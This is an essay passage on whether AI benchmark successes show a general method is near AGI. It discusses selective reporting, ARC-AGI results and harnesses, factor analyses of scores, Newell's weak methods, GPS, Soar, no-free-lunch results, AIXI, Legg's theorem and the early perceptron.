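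The inputs are invented, and the 0.4 chance that a narrow method succeeds on a task matters as much as the number of tasks. If engineers refit a method by hand for each task, even a narrow method may succeed 70% of the time. Five fully independent successes then raise the probability to only 0.18, no higher than in the 0.4 case when the tasks all succeed or fail together.

A hypothesis can also gain support by connecting findings that otherwise seem unrelated. Wayne Myrvold proposed in 2003 that a hypothesis h unifies two findings, e₁ and e₂, to the extent that it makes one more informative about the other:

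U = log [P(e₂ | e₁, h) / P(e₂ | h)] − log [P(e₂ | e₁) / P(e₂)].

The two findings' total support for h is the sum of their separate support plus U. In the worked example, the first term of U is zero because the successes are independent given h, and U comes out slightly negative. The bare claim that a method is general therefore gets no credit for unification, since it doesn't connect a translation score with an arithmetic score. A more specific claim could get that credit if it let people calculate one score from the other.

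### Unreported failures and chosen tasks

The figure of 0.78 assumes that the forecaster hears about every attempt. Suppose researchers try ten tasks and announce five that worked. An outsider can infer only that at least five of the ten succeeded. The chance of that is over 0.99 if the method is general and 0.37 if it is not, so the probability of generality rises from 0.1 to only 0.23. If the outsider then learns that the other five attempts failed, the probability falls below 0.02. If the researchers had instead tried twenty tasks and announced five successes, the probability would rise only to 0.105. The outsider often doesn't know how many attempts there were, and so can't tell which of these probabilities applies.

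Dewey's 2016 list of striking results has this weakness by design, and Karnofsky's inventory of open problems was a partial remedy.

The way researchers choose tasks can weaken the evidence even when nobody hides a failure. They prefer problems with plenty of data, quick feedback and a clear score, and they start with the ones where their method looks promising. This raises the chance of success whether or not the method is general. If that chance rises from 0.8 to 0.9 for a general method and from 0.4 to 0.7 for a narrow one, five independent successes raise the probability that the method is general from a prior of 0.1 to only 0.28.

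The best way to avoid picking tasks that suit the method is to have someone else choose them, preferably someone who expects the method to fail, and to fix the list before anyone sees the results. Chatbots partly meet this condition because their users bring whatever work they have. But users return with the kinds of work that went well, so their choices also become selective over time.

### What successes reveal about the tasks

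Adnan Darwiche, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, offered another explanation in the late 2010s. He accepted that neural networks had succeeded at many tasks, but thought researchers had learned more about the tasks than about the networks. Theorists had known for decades that a large enough network can represent any relationship between inputs and outputs, so it was unsurprising that some network could map photographs to labels. In his view, researchers had discovered that this particular mapping is simple enough for a network of practical size, that they could estimate it with the data and computers they had, and that recognising a dog requires no explicit knowledge about dogs.

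On this account, a run of successes shows that more tasks than expected are easy in this sense. Whether the next task is also easy depends on that task, and the method's record on other tasks is only indirect evidence.

Darwiche also thought that researchers had changed what they counted as success. Early work on machine translation measured how far a program fell short of a perfect translation, whereas someone reading a foreign web page compares the result with having no translation and is happy with the gist. He doubted that the tasks machines had mastered required human-level intelligence, since eagles lack it and still see better than any machine of the time. When people objected that no animal plays Go, he answered that a calculator beats everyone at arithmetic without being intelligent. He added that AlphaGo combined its neural networks with several much older techniques.

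His main point is compatible with the generality step, up to a limit. Any method is general over some range of tasks. If many tasks share a structure that gradient descent can exploit, then gradient descent is general over those tasks, and it makes little difference whether we attribute its success to the method or to the world. But his account rules out assuming, without checking, that gradient descent is also general over tasks outside that range, because they may lack the structure.

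Darwiche left open how far the range of tasks would extend, and it has extended a long way. Relaxed standards can't explain success in mathematics, where a proof is either valid or not, and no animal does anything comparable to proving theorems. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) notes that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Levent Alpöge produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's model Claude.

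The systems have also changed in a direction that Darwiche favoured. He thought of a network as a function that maps inputs to outputs without reasoning in between, and he wanted researchers to combine such functions with explicit models of the world. Current systems write out long chains of intermediate steps and can run programs as they work. His doubts about fitting single-pass functions may well have been right, but they apply less to a trained system that can build explicit models when a task requires them.

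### Skill that developers can buy

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, argues that a high score is weak evidence of a system's intelligence unless we also know how the system achieved it. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmarks, uses his definition of intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. The measure takes account of what the system had built in at the start (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience), and how far the test differs from the practice. If two programs play chess equally well, but one learned from a hundred games and the other from a hundred million, the first is much more intelligent by this measure. With unlimited priors or unlimited training data, developers can give a system as much skill as they like.

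This could undermine the assumption that most affects the worked example's result, that a narrow method succeeds less often than a general one. If developers can supply enough data for every task, the two succeed equally often. Success then doesn't change the odds that a method is general, whether it succeeds on five tasks or a thousand.

The objection counts against generality more than against AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. But a system that can do nearly all human intellectual work only needs to have the skills, however it got them. A company could in principle pay for all of them, at a cost that grows with the number of skills.

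The ARC-AGI tests are meant to make it difficult to score well through prior knowledge or training on the same puzzles. A puzzle in the first two versions consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only elementary concepts, such as that of an object, and the scored ones are supposed to be new to the system. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3-preview scored over 75% on ARC-AGI-1. Chollet responded, in remarks that Willison (2025) reproduced, that a pass meant a system had some ability beyond memorised skill, but that it "says rather little" about how close the system was to human intelligence.

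Laboratories then began to tune their systems to the particular logic of these puzzles, according to the technology news site The Decoder. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the competition's technical report, concluded that the reasoning of leading models remained "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage", and that this had produced new forms of benchmark contamination. Laboratories could now improve their systems' scores through such tuning, at least to some extent, which had not been possible before.

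ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games that have no instructions or stated goal. The player has to experiment, work out the rules, guess the aim and then plan. People could solve all the games. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% at launch, which the benchmark's makers took as a sign of how far AI remained from human adaptability.

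That gap closed within six months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, released in September, scored 99.9% in its best run. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions they needed to finish each level. Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize had expected action counts to still distinguish people from machines even after machines could finish the games. By November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 had reached 98.5%, 95.8% and 100% on the three benchmarks.

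The scores depend a great deal on the software around the model, which researchers call a harness. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Another version preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the first and 99.9% with the second. The December 2026 figures that Faisal reports show the same pattern:

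| Model | Standard harness | With the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Many press reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the 7.8% came from the standard harness, and admitted that TNW had made the same comparison. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, so although both reported scores were accurate, comparing them exaggerated the progress.

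In this case, the choice of harness probably doesn't supply skill that the model lacks. OpenAI had already tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by turning on the same two features, which contain no knowledge of the games and help with any long task. People playing the games also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The score with these features on therefore seems the fairer measure of what the trained model can do, although ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to pass with the standard harness as well.

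Astra's notes are further evidence that it did not rely on memorised answers. It recorded the positions of objects and the rules of each game in a compact algebraic shorthand that it made up as it played. In a third harness, which let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added rules for combat and a model of the moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened. This is close to the explicit modelling that Darwiche found lacking in neural networks.

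Still, ARC Prize counts only the experience a system gains within each game, not what the model learned beforehand, including any practice on similar games. ARC Prize published 25 of the games, and developers can build more like them. A narrow system can score surprisingly high on a fixed format. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2. The previous year's competition winner scored 24.03%, though on a different set of puzzles. The measure also leaves out price. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted.

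The results weaken Chollet's objection but don't refute it. No one could have prepared Astra for a particular hidden game, and memorised solutions can't easily explain how quickly it worked out the rules. It is easier to prepare a system for short, rule-governed games in general. ARC Prize itself declines to call Astra AGI, on the grounds that the games, unlike the real world, are deterministic and closed-ended. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require a system to come up with new ideas.

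Some of the successful systems may not have been simple. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 with an open language model on very limited hardware. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, several agents wrote and tested programs independently, and another agent revised their answers. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, each agent kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. Frieder attributes the scores to many complementary choices rather than to any single component, so the entry is a poor example of "a few simple techniques". But much of the engineering went into fitting a model of 176 billion parameters onto the few graphics processors the competition allowed, which has little to do with solving puzzles.

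### One factor in many scores

Language models that do well at arithmetic also tend to do well at reading comprehension and programming. One possible explanation is a single general ability. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) measured this pattern in 77 language models from 21 families, using benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most across the models, then the combination that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on.

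The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and the first three for about 97%. The first is roughly an average of all the scores. The second gives extra weight to mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflects programming. Ruan and colleagues cite two earlier studies with similar results. Ilić found that a single factor explained 85% of performance on two public leaderboards, and Burnell and colleagues found that three factors explained 82% of the variation on a different set of tests.

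The components also follow compute. For a model m in family f, trained with compute C, Ruan and colleagues found

S ≈ θ·log C + ν,

where S is the model's position on a component and θ and ν are constants for the family. For the first component, this straight line explained more than 90% of the variation within each family. Families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, but the abilities themselves seem to be much the same. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, Ruan and colleagues could predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, a system that carries out tasks in several steps. They also registered their fitted formulas in advance so that later models could test them.

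This kind of connection counts in a claim's favor under Myrvold's measure. A claim that lets people calculate a score on agent tasks from scores on school-style questions is easier to prove wrong than "the method is general", so it gains more support when the calculated score is correct.

The same correlations make a long list of benchmark records weaker evidence. If one component carries 80% of the variation, the benchmarks are far from independent. A common way to count effective dimensions is to divide one by the sum of the components' squared shares, which gives at most about 1.6 for this table. Variation between models isn't quite the same as the dependence between tasks in the worked example, but the result suggests that a forecaster who sees eight such records should have an estimate nearer to 0.18 than to 0.78.

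The research group Epoch AI condenses many benchmarks into one number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is about

σ(α·(C − D)),

where C is now the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α controls how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Fitting the formula to all the available scores at once puts models on the same scale even if they took different tests. That is useful for tracking progress when old benchmarks become too easy. But the formula gives each model a single capability from the outset, so the existence of an index value is no evidence that there is one ability to measure. The components in the 2024 analysis need similar care. As *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, Ruan and colleagues set their "capabilities"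 directly equal to the first three components of the table of scores. They are summaries of the scores, and nobody observed them separately.

Psychologists had this argument more than a hundred years ago. In 1904 Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor, g, to explain it. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same pattern can arise with no general factor at all. In his model, the mind contains a large number N of small, independent elements, later called bonds, and each test draws on a random selection of them. If test i uses a fraction pᵢ of the bonds and test j a fraction pⱼ, they will share about N·pᵢ·pⱼ bonds. When every bond varies equally between people and a score is the sum of the bonds used, the correlation between the two tests is

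r = √(pᵢ·pⱼ).

This correlation is √pᵢ times √pⱼ, a product of one number for each test, which is exactly the pattern a single common factor would produce. If eight tests each use 80% of the bonds, every pair has a correlation of 0.8, and the first principal component accounts for (1 + 7 × 0.8)/8, or about 83%, of the variation. This is close to what Ruan and colleagues found, even though the model contains thousands of unrelated elements and no general ability.

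Thomson's explanation also applies easily to language models. An arithmetic word problem draws on vocabulary, instruction following, memory of number facts and much else, and a programming exercise draws on many of the same things. Compute is an even simpler explanation. A developer with a larger budget trains a larger model on more text, and the model gets better at nearly everything. Similarly, a rich school has both a better library and better sports fields because the same budget pays for them, which isn't evidence that libraries and sports fields work by the same mechanism.

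The factor is also less direct evidence for the generality step than it seems. Principal components describe differences between models, and nearly all the language models in such studies were built with much the same method. Whatever the models have in common adds nothing to the variation, so the analysis can't show whether the shared method is general. The studies do show that putting more compute into this method raised scores across the whole range of tests, which is useful evidence about what resources can achieve.

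Correlations alone can't settle whether Spearman or Thomson was right. Researchers can learn more by experimenting on the models themselves. For example, they can train a model only on mathematics and measure whether it improves at law, or disable part of a network and record which abilities suffer. Damage to a single mechanism behind every score should lower them all, whereas damage to a few of many separate bonds should lower some scores a little and leave others unchanged.

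## Why a general method can still be a weak one

If experiments of this kind did find one mechanism behind all the scores, the generality step would hold, but a forecaster would still need to know how well the mechanism works and how much computation it needs. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, distinguished generality from power in a 1969 article on ill-structured problems. A method's generality is the range of problems it applies to, and its power is how efficiently it solves them. Newell expected methods to lose power as they gained generality, because a method that applies to almost any problem can't rely on facts that hold only for some. He called the most general methods weak methods.

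### A lock with ten dials

The simplest weak method is generate-and-test. A generator proposes possible answers, and a test accepts or rejects each one. For example, a lock with ten dials, each with the digits 0 to 9, has 10 billion combinations, so someone who tries one every second may need up to 317 years to open it.

Suppose that each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit. The person can then set the dials one at a time, which takes at most 10 × 10 = 100 trials, or less than two minutes. The search is faster because the person knows that a click marks a correct digit and that each dial can be set independently, not because the person is cleverer. If only some dials click, the person has less information and the search takes longer. With k silent dials, it takes at most 10(10 − k) + 10ᵏ trials, which is 1,070 for three silent dials and about 100 million for eight.

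Bennett and Dietterich, in *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods*, also use a combination safe as their standard case. They point out that the only way to open a well-designed safe is to try the combinations. For other problems, they describe improvement as moving knowledge out of the test and into the generator. To solve x + 7 = 12, a program could try whole numbers in turn and check each one. A better program rearranges the equation and generates only 12 − 7. The second program gains power by giving up generality, since it can only subtract 7 from 12, while the first can also solve x² + 3x = 40 if someone gives it a new test.

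Bennett and Dietterich tried to derive the other weak methods from generate-and-test in this way. One was hill climbing, which repeatedly moves to the nearby state that scores best. Most of the derivations worked, though some required restating the test first. In *Automatic Problem Solving*, Sacerdoti judged that weak methods were not enough in practice for problems of any significant complexity.

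Newell's trade-off is only a tendency. Transformers predict text with less compute than LSTMs and are no narrower, so a new general method can improve on an old one without losing generality. Rules of thumb don't follow the trade-off neatly either. In *The Problems with Problem Solving*, Ohlsson (2012) recounts AI researcher Douglas Lenat's observation that the most useful rules are either very specific or very general. "Push the red button at the front left" is useful for one brand of projector, and "find the power button" is useful for any electrical device. A rule for projectors in general is less precise than the first and applies to fewer devices than the second.

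### The General Problem Solver

The best historical example of a general method without much power is the General Problem Solver (GPS), which Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon began in 1957. Their earlier program, the Logic Theorist, proved theorems, but everything in it was specific to logic. GPS kept its problem-solving procedure separate from the description of each task, which is why Newell later described it as "the first program to have pretensions to generality" (quoted in Laird and Rosenbloom's *In Pursuit of Mind*, 1992).

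The procedure was means-ends analysis, which Newell and Simon had noticed in recordings of people thinking aloud. The program compares the current state with the goal and picks the most important difference. It then looks in a table for an operator (an allowed action) that reduces differences of that kind. If the operator can't be applied yet, making it applicable becomes a new goal, which the program handles in the same way.

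In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, three discs of different sizes start on peg A, with the largest at the bottom, and all three have to end up on peg C. Only one disc may move at a time, and no disc may rest on a smaller one. Suppose people have told the program that a misplaced large disc matters more than a misplaced small one.

1. The largest disc is not on C. It can't move there because two discs lie on top of it, so the new goal is to get both onto B.
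2. The medium disc can't move to B while the small one covers it. The program moves the small disc to C and the medium disc to B.
3. The small disc is now in the way on C. The program moves it to B, on top of the medium disc, and then moves the largest disc to C.
4. The most important remaining difference is that the medium disc is not on C. The program moves the small disc to A and the medium disc to C.
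5. It moves the small disc to C.

This takes seven moves, the fewest possible, largely because of how people ranked the differences. If they rank the smallest disc first, the same procedure takes 13 moves, because the program keeps putting the small disc in place and then has to move it again.

In their 1969 book on GPS, George Ernst and Newell reported on eleven tasks. The table gives six of them, with some of the knowledge each required.

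| Task | What people had to supply |
|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | The legal moves and the importance of each disc |
| Missionaries and cannibals | The possible boatloads and the rule that cannibals may never outnumber missionaries |
| Symbolic integration | Standard integrals and ways to transform an expression |
| Parsing sentences | A grammar and the category of each word |
| Monkey and bananas | Actions such as walking, pushing a box and climbing on it |
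| Water jugs | The sizes of the jugs and the actions of filling, emptying and pouring |

The others were proving a theorem in logic, continuing a series of letters, a second river-crossing puzzle, a puzzle with three coins, and the bridges of Königsberg. The bridges problem asks for a walk that crosses each of seven bridges exactly once. Leonhard Euler proved in the eighteenth century that no such walk exists, by counting the bridges that meet at each piece of land. GPS could search for a route but could not conclude that none existed.

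By 1969, one simple technique had worked on logic, calculus, grammar and puzzles, so a forecaster could reasonably have asserted premise 1 of the argument. But the tasks were less varied than they look. Each had a known starting point, a definite goal and a short list of allowed actions, so they shared a format, as the Atari games did. GPS was also weak on tasks that other programs could do well. It managed only a few simple integrals, whereas SAINT, a program that James Slagle wrote in 1961 solely for integration, solved 84 of 86 problems, many from university exams.

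### Why GPS stalled

The table linking differences to operators was a crucial part of GPS, and people had to write a new one for each kind of task. Ohlsson concludes that the mechanism was not really independent of the task. This was especially awkward for a theory of human problem solving. GPS was meant to explain how people solve unfamiliar problems, so its defenders couldn't say that people had learned the table from earlier experience with the same problem.

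People also had to decide how to describe each problem, which is often the hard part. Laird and Rosenbloom give the example of a puzzle in which each letter stands for a digit and DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. If D is 5, the last column gives 5 + 5 = 10, so T is 0 and a 1 carries into the next column. A program that keeps track of carries has a much easier search than one that only assigns digits to letters and checks the total. GPS never addressed how to find the better description. Judging by its title, *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* (Ernst and Newell, 1967) was already about how to describe problems.

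Means-ends analysis had its own limits. Its subroutines had no access to the larger goal and could keep searching deeper along an unpromising line. It also favours moves that reduce the distance to the goal, and some problems require moves that increase it. In the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two. The shortest solution has eleven crossings, five of which bring people back. GPS could solve it, but Ohlsson cites a 1974 experiment by James Greeno in which people found the solution through short runs of forward moves, without the stack of subgoals that GPS used.

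Researchers found they could reproduce an expert's performance with little attention to general principles if they could identify what the expert knew. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, dates the argument over search and knowledge to about 1965–1980. He thought the argument had broadened the field without overturning the earlier approach. Programs that relied on knowledge still ended up using search, except when the problems were very easy relative to the knowledge people had put in.

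This is a fair defence of weak methods, but it doesn't justify inferring that general intelligence is near. Each time people extended GPS to a new task, they did much of the intellectual work themselves. A forecaster who counted the program's successes would have missed how little of that work it had taken over.

### A universal weak method

According to a National Academy of Sciences memoir (2024), Newell focused increasingly on the inflexibilities that had kept GPS and related programs from becoming a fully general theory of the mind. In *A Universal Weak Method*, Laird and Newell (1983) proposed a way to organise knowledge so that a program would search in whatever manner its knowledge allowed, without choosing from a set of ready-made methods.

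In *Soar*, Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1986) describe the system in which they developed the idea. Soar treats every task as a search through possible states, and separate rules express preferences among the available moves. A programmer can make it do hill climbing without writing a rule that mentions hill climbing, by adding a way to compare states and a rule that prefers moves to better ones. If a task has only one operator, which produces candidate answers, Soar behaves like generate-and-test. More than a dozen weak methods appear in this way when Soar has the relevant knowledge.

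One experiment measured how much such knowledge helps. Laird and colleagues had Soar configure a computer, a job that another program, R1, already did commercially. With 232 rules and no specific advice about which moves to prefer, Soar needed 1,731 decision cycles. Adding two rules of such advice cut that to 243, and another eight cut it to 150. Together, the ten rules reduced the running time from 29 minutes to 2.5. The original 232 rules mattered too. Many of them described computer parts and how to fit them together, knowledge that people had originally written for R1.

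Soar could also produce some of its own knowledge. When it reached a subgoal by searching, it stored the result as a new rule, called a chunk, and could skip the search the next time. This answers part of the complaint about GPS. Laird and colleagues also argue that an intelligent system can't do without weak methods, because it starts with little knowledge of any new problem.

Bennett and Dietterich object that the universal weak method only combines pieces of knowledge that people have found elsewhere. It has no general procedure for turning a weak problem-solver into a strong one. They quote Laird and Newell's admission that the automatic combination must fail once knowledge of a task becomes complex enough, and that nobody knew at what point. Soar's makers listed acquiring new tasks automatically and creating representations among the major features it still lacked in 1986. People had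 done both jobs for GPS as well.

### No free lunch

Newell based his trade-off on experience with programs. The no-free-lunch theorems are related mathematical results. David Wolpert proved versions for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready published the best-known version, for optimisation, in 1997.

There are eight sequences of three bits. A predictor that guesses each bit after seeing the earlier ones makes 24 guesses over all eight sequences. It gets exactly 12 right, whether it looks for patterns or always guesses 0. This is because after any given beginning, half the sequences continue with 0 and half with 1, so either guess is right half the time.

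For optimisation, let f assign a value to every possible answer in a finite set. A search method a tries m different answers and records the list d of values it finds. Then

Σ_f P(d | f, m, a) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, b)

for any two methods a and b, where the sum covers every possible function f. If all functions are equally likely, no method finds good answers sooner than any other. In terms of the lock, a click would be as likely to accompany a wrong digit as a right one, and listening would be useless.

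The theorems show that no method is better than the rest on every problem, and that any advantage depends on the fit between the method and the problems it is used on. They don't rule out a powerful general method, because the average gives equal weight to every function, and nearly all functions are noise. Counting programs shows that fewer than one bit string in 500 has a description at least ten bits shorter than itself, but photographs, sentences and bank records nearly always compress by far more than that.

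A method can do well across the structured problems people care about while doing badly on noise, which nobody needs to predict. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed in 2001 that the no free lunch theorem for optimisation holds for a subset of functions only if the subset includes every rearrangement of each function's values. Scrambling the pixels of a photograph is such a rearrangement, and real collections of photographs don't contain all the scrambled versions.

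There is also some evidence that neural networks favour simple structures. Micah Goldblum and colleagues reported in 2023 that networks designed for images can compress tables of data unrelated to images, and that even untrained language models tend to generate simple sequences. The same preference for simplicity seems to help in many domains, which makes it plausible that a single method could be both broad and useful. But this evidence doesn't settle whether the remaining tasks have a structure that the method can learn from a practical amount of data.

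### Perfect generality on one line

If simplicity is what real problems share, a predictor could favour simple explanations from the start. Ray Solomonoff worked out the ideal version in 1964. Take every program p that prints an output starting with the data x seen so far, and give it a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. The total weight is

M(x) = Σ_p 2^(−|p|).

A program that is ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x is the data so far and x1 is that data followed by a 1.

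This predictor learns fast. If a program of k bits prints the true sequence, that program stays in the sum forever, so M never falls below 2⁻ᵏ. M starts at no more than 1. Each time the predictor predicts the wrong bit, the right bit has at most half of the weight, so M falls by at least half. This can happen at most k times. For any sequence that a 1,000-bit program can print, the predictor therefore makes at most 1,000 mistakes, even over a billion bits. A similar guarantee covers sequences with a random element.

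AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, extends the idea from prediction to action. It considers every program q that could be producing its observations and rewards, and chooses the policy π that maximises

Σ_q 2^(−|q|) · R(π, q),

where the sum covers the programs that fit its experience so far and R is the total reward π would earn if q were the true environment. The same line covers chess, office work and physics, provided someone can express success as a reward.

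Neither formula can run on a computer. Computing M requires knowing which programs will eventually print the data, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide in general whether a program will ever finish. Hutter also defined a version that considers only programs of at most l bits and allows each one t steps, but it needs on the order of t·2ˡ steps for every action. With l = 300, enough for about 37 characters of code, 2ˡ is larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The lock with silent dials also requires trying combinations one by one, though it has far fewer of them.

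Even in theory, AIXI's behavior depends on the programming language used to measure program length. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a bad choice of language can keep AIXI in a mediocre routine forever, because the formula then gives too much weight to environments that punish any departure from it.

AIXI is the clearest counterexample to the unqualified nearness step. It is very short and fully general, and it has been available since 2000 without bringing AGI within reach. It leaves open how well an approximation that is practical to run could perform. Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues built one that learned tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker game and a version of Pac-Man. To make it practical, they replaced the set of all programs with a much narrower class of models, giving up some generality for power, as Newell would have expected.

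### Legg's theorem

Solomonoff's predictor is simple but uncomputable. In 2006, Shane Legg asked whether a computable predictor could be both simple and powerful. He defined a predictor as learning a sequence if it predicts every bit correctly after some point. Specifically, he asked how complex a predictor must be to learn every sequence that can be described in at most n bits.

The proof uses a sequence designed to defeat the predictor. Take any computable predictor p. Run it on the bits so far, and let the next bit be the opposite of whatever it predicts. The result is a perfectly definite sequence on which p is wrong every time. A program for this sequence needs only a copy of p and a few instructions to reverse its guesses, so the sequence's description length is at most K(p) + c, where K(p) is the description length of p and c is a small constant. If p can learn every sequence of up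 to n bits of complexity, this one must be more complex than n. Therefore

K(p) > n − c.

A predictor guaranteed to work on more complex sequences has to be more complex itself. Legg also proved that for each n, some predictor only slightly longer than n bits is guaranteed to work on all sequences of complexity up to n bits. But beyond a certain n, no fixed system of mathematical axioms can prove that any particular predictor has this guarantee. He saw this as a limit on how far mathematicians could develop such predictors by proof.

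The theorem concerns only a guarantee of learning every sequence up to a given complexity, including one constructed to defeat the predictor. A short program may fail on that sequence and still predict weather, prose and stock movements as well as any program can. The minimum length is also modest by the standards of ordinary software, and computing time is a far tighter limit in practice. Legg's bound alone would allow a program as long as Karpathy's *nanochat*, about 2.7 million bits, to learn every sequence with a description of roughly that length.

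A predictor doesn't escape the theorem just by learning from data. Legg's predictor has access to all of the sequence so far and may learn from it by any rule, including gradient descent. A short learning program that starts from nothing is still a short predictor, so a short program can generate a sequence that it fails to predict.

A model trained beforehand on *other* data can take most of its complexity from that data, so it can satisfy Legg's bound for a much larger n than the training program could alone. A reversed sequence still exists for the trained model, but describing it may require billions of bits, so it is unlikely to be a problem.

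Legg's guarantee requires complexity, but complexity is not enough for skill, since a network trained on random digits would be complex and useless. The data must contain the regularities that the task depends on. A learning method could in principle learn from examples the kind of table that people wrote for GPS, which links each difference to a useful action. How much this helps with a new task depends on whether suitable examples exist, how many the method needs, and whether its design can represent what they have in common.

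## Perceptrons

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, proposed the perceptron in 1957. It learned from examples, so people didn't have to write a new table for each task, as they did with GPS. But for some tasks, no setting of its weights gives the right answers, no matter how many examples it is trained on.

Rosenblatt mainly wanted to explain brains. Rosenblatt (1958) opened *The Perceptron* by asking how a living thing senses, stores and uses information. In *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1962) still called the perceptron "first and foremost a brain model". Engineers and reporters were more interested in what it could do.

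### The learning rule

A simple perceptron has three layers. Sensory units respond to light. Each association unit receives signals from some of the sensory units through fixed connections, often random ones, and turns on if the signals add up to a threshold. A response unit then computes

s = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + v₃a₃ + …,

where aᵢ is 1 if association unit i is on and 0 if it is off, and vᵢ is that unit's weight. The answer is +1 if s is positive and −1 if it is negative. Only the weights v change during training.

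The trainer shows a pattern and compares the answer with the correct one, R. If they agree, nothing changes. If they disagree, every association unit that is on has its weight moved a small step η towards the correct answer:

vᵢ ← vᵢ + η·R·aᵢ.

Suppose three association units have weights 0.5, −0.8 and 0.3, and a pattern turns on the first two. Then s = 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, and the perceptron outputs −1. If the correct output is +1 and η is 0.2, the first two weights become 0.7 and −0.6, and the third stays at 0.3. The same pattern now gives s = 0.1, so the output is +1, which is correct.

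The Mark I carried out this rule in hardware. *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) describes a grid of 20 by 20 photocells, 512 association units and eight response units. Each weight was the position of an electrical dial with its own small motor. After a wrong answer, the operator flipped a switch, and the motors slowly turned the dials of the active units. The operator checked the answer every few seconds and switched the motors off once it was right. The machine had 512 weights, about an eighth as many as Karpathy's 200-line program.

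Rosenblatt and his colleagues proved that if some set of weights classifies all the training patterns correctly, the rule finds such a set after a finite number of corrections. This holds for any starting weights and any order of the patterns, as long as each pattern keeps recurring. Novikoff (1963), in *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons*, gave a short proof and recalled that early versions were unclear enough to make "reasonable men" doubt the theorem.

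For the proof, let x be the list of a's for a pattern, multiplied by R, so that an answer is correct when v·x > 0. Assume a solution y of length 1 exists, with y·x ≥ γ for every pattern and some positive γ, and that no x is longer than D. The weights v all start at zero, and each correction adds x to v.

- Each correction raises v·y by at least γ. After n corrections, v is therefore at least nγ long.
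- Corrections happen only when v·x ≤ 0, so each one raises the squared length of v by at most D². After n corrections, v is at most D√n long.

Both can be true only if nγ ≤ D√n, which means n ≤ (D/γ)². If D is 10 and γ is 0.1, the perceptron needs at most 10,000 corrections.

The proof assumes that y exists. As Novikoff put it, the perceptron will learn a classification "if the dichotomy is within the capacity of the perceptron at all". We can't tell from the theorem which classifications those are, and it guarantees nothing about patterns outside the training set.

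### The claims and the tests

The press covered the perceptron before the machine was built. In July 1958 the Navy, which funded the work, showed reporters a simulation on an IBM 704 computer. The simulation had learned to tell cards with squares on the left from cards with squares on the right, according to newspaper text that Dobson and Mosteirin (2025) reworked into poems in *perceptron*. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the eventual machine to walk, talk, see, write and be conscious of its existence. A few days later the paper ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison*. A Tulsa newspaper wrote of a "Frankenstein Monster". Rosenblatt later complained that the press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds".

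His own claims were more careful than these, but still ambitious. In his laboratory's magazine that summer, Rosenblatt (1958) announced that there would soon be a machine that would recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control". He said he had a proof that one type of perceptron would form meaningful concepts in any environment. He imagined later machines that would translate speech, write abstracts of scientific papers, land aircraft and explore space as robot passengers. He added that nobody could yet evaluate such speculation, and that he didn't expect practical applications soon. When The New Yorker asked him that December what the perceptron couldn't do, he answered, "Love. Hope. Despair. Human nature, in short."

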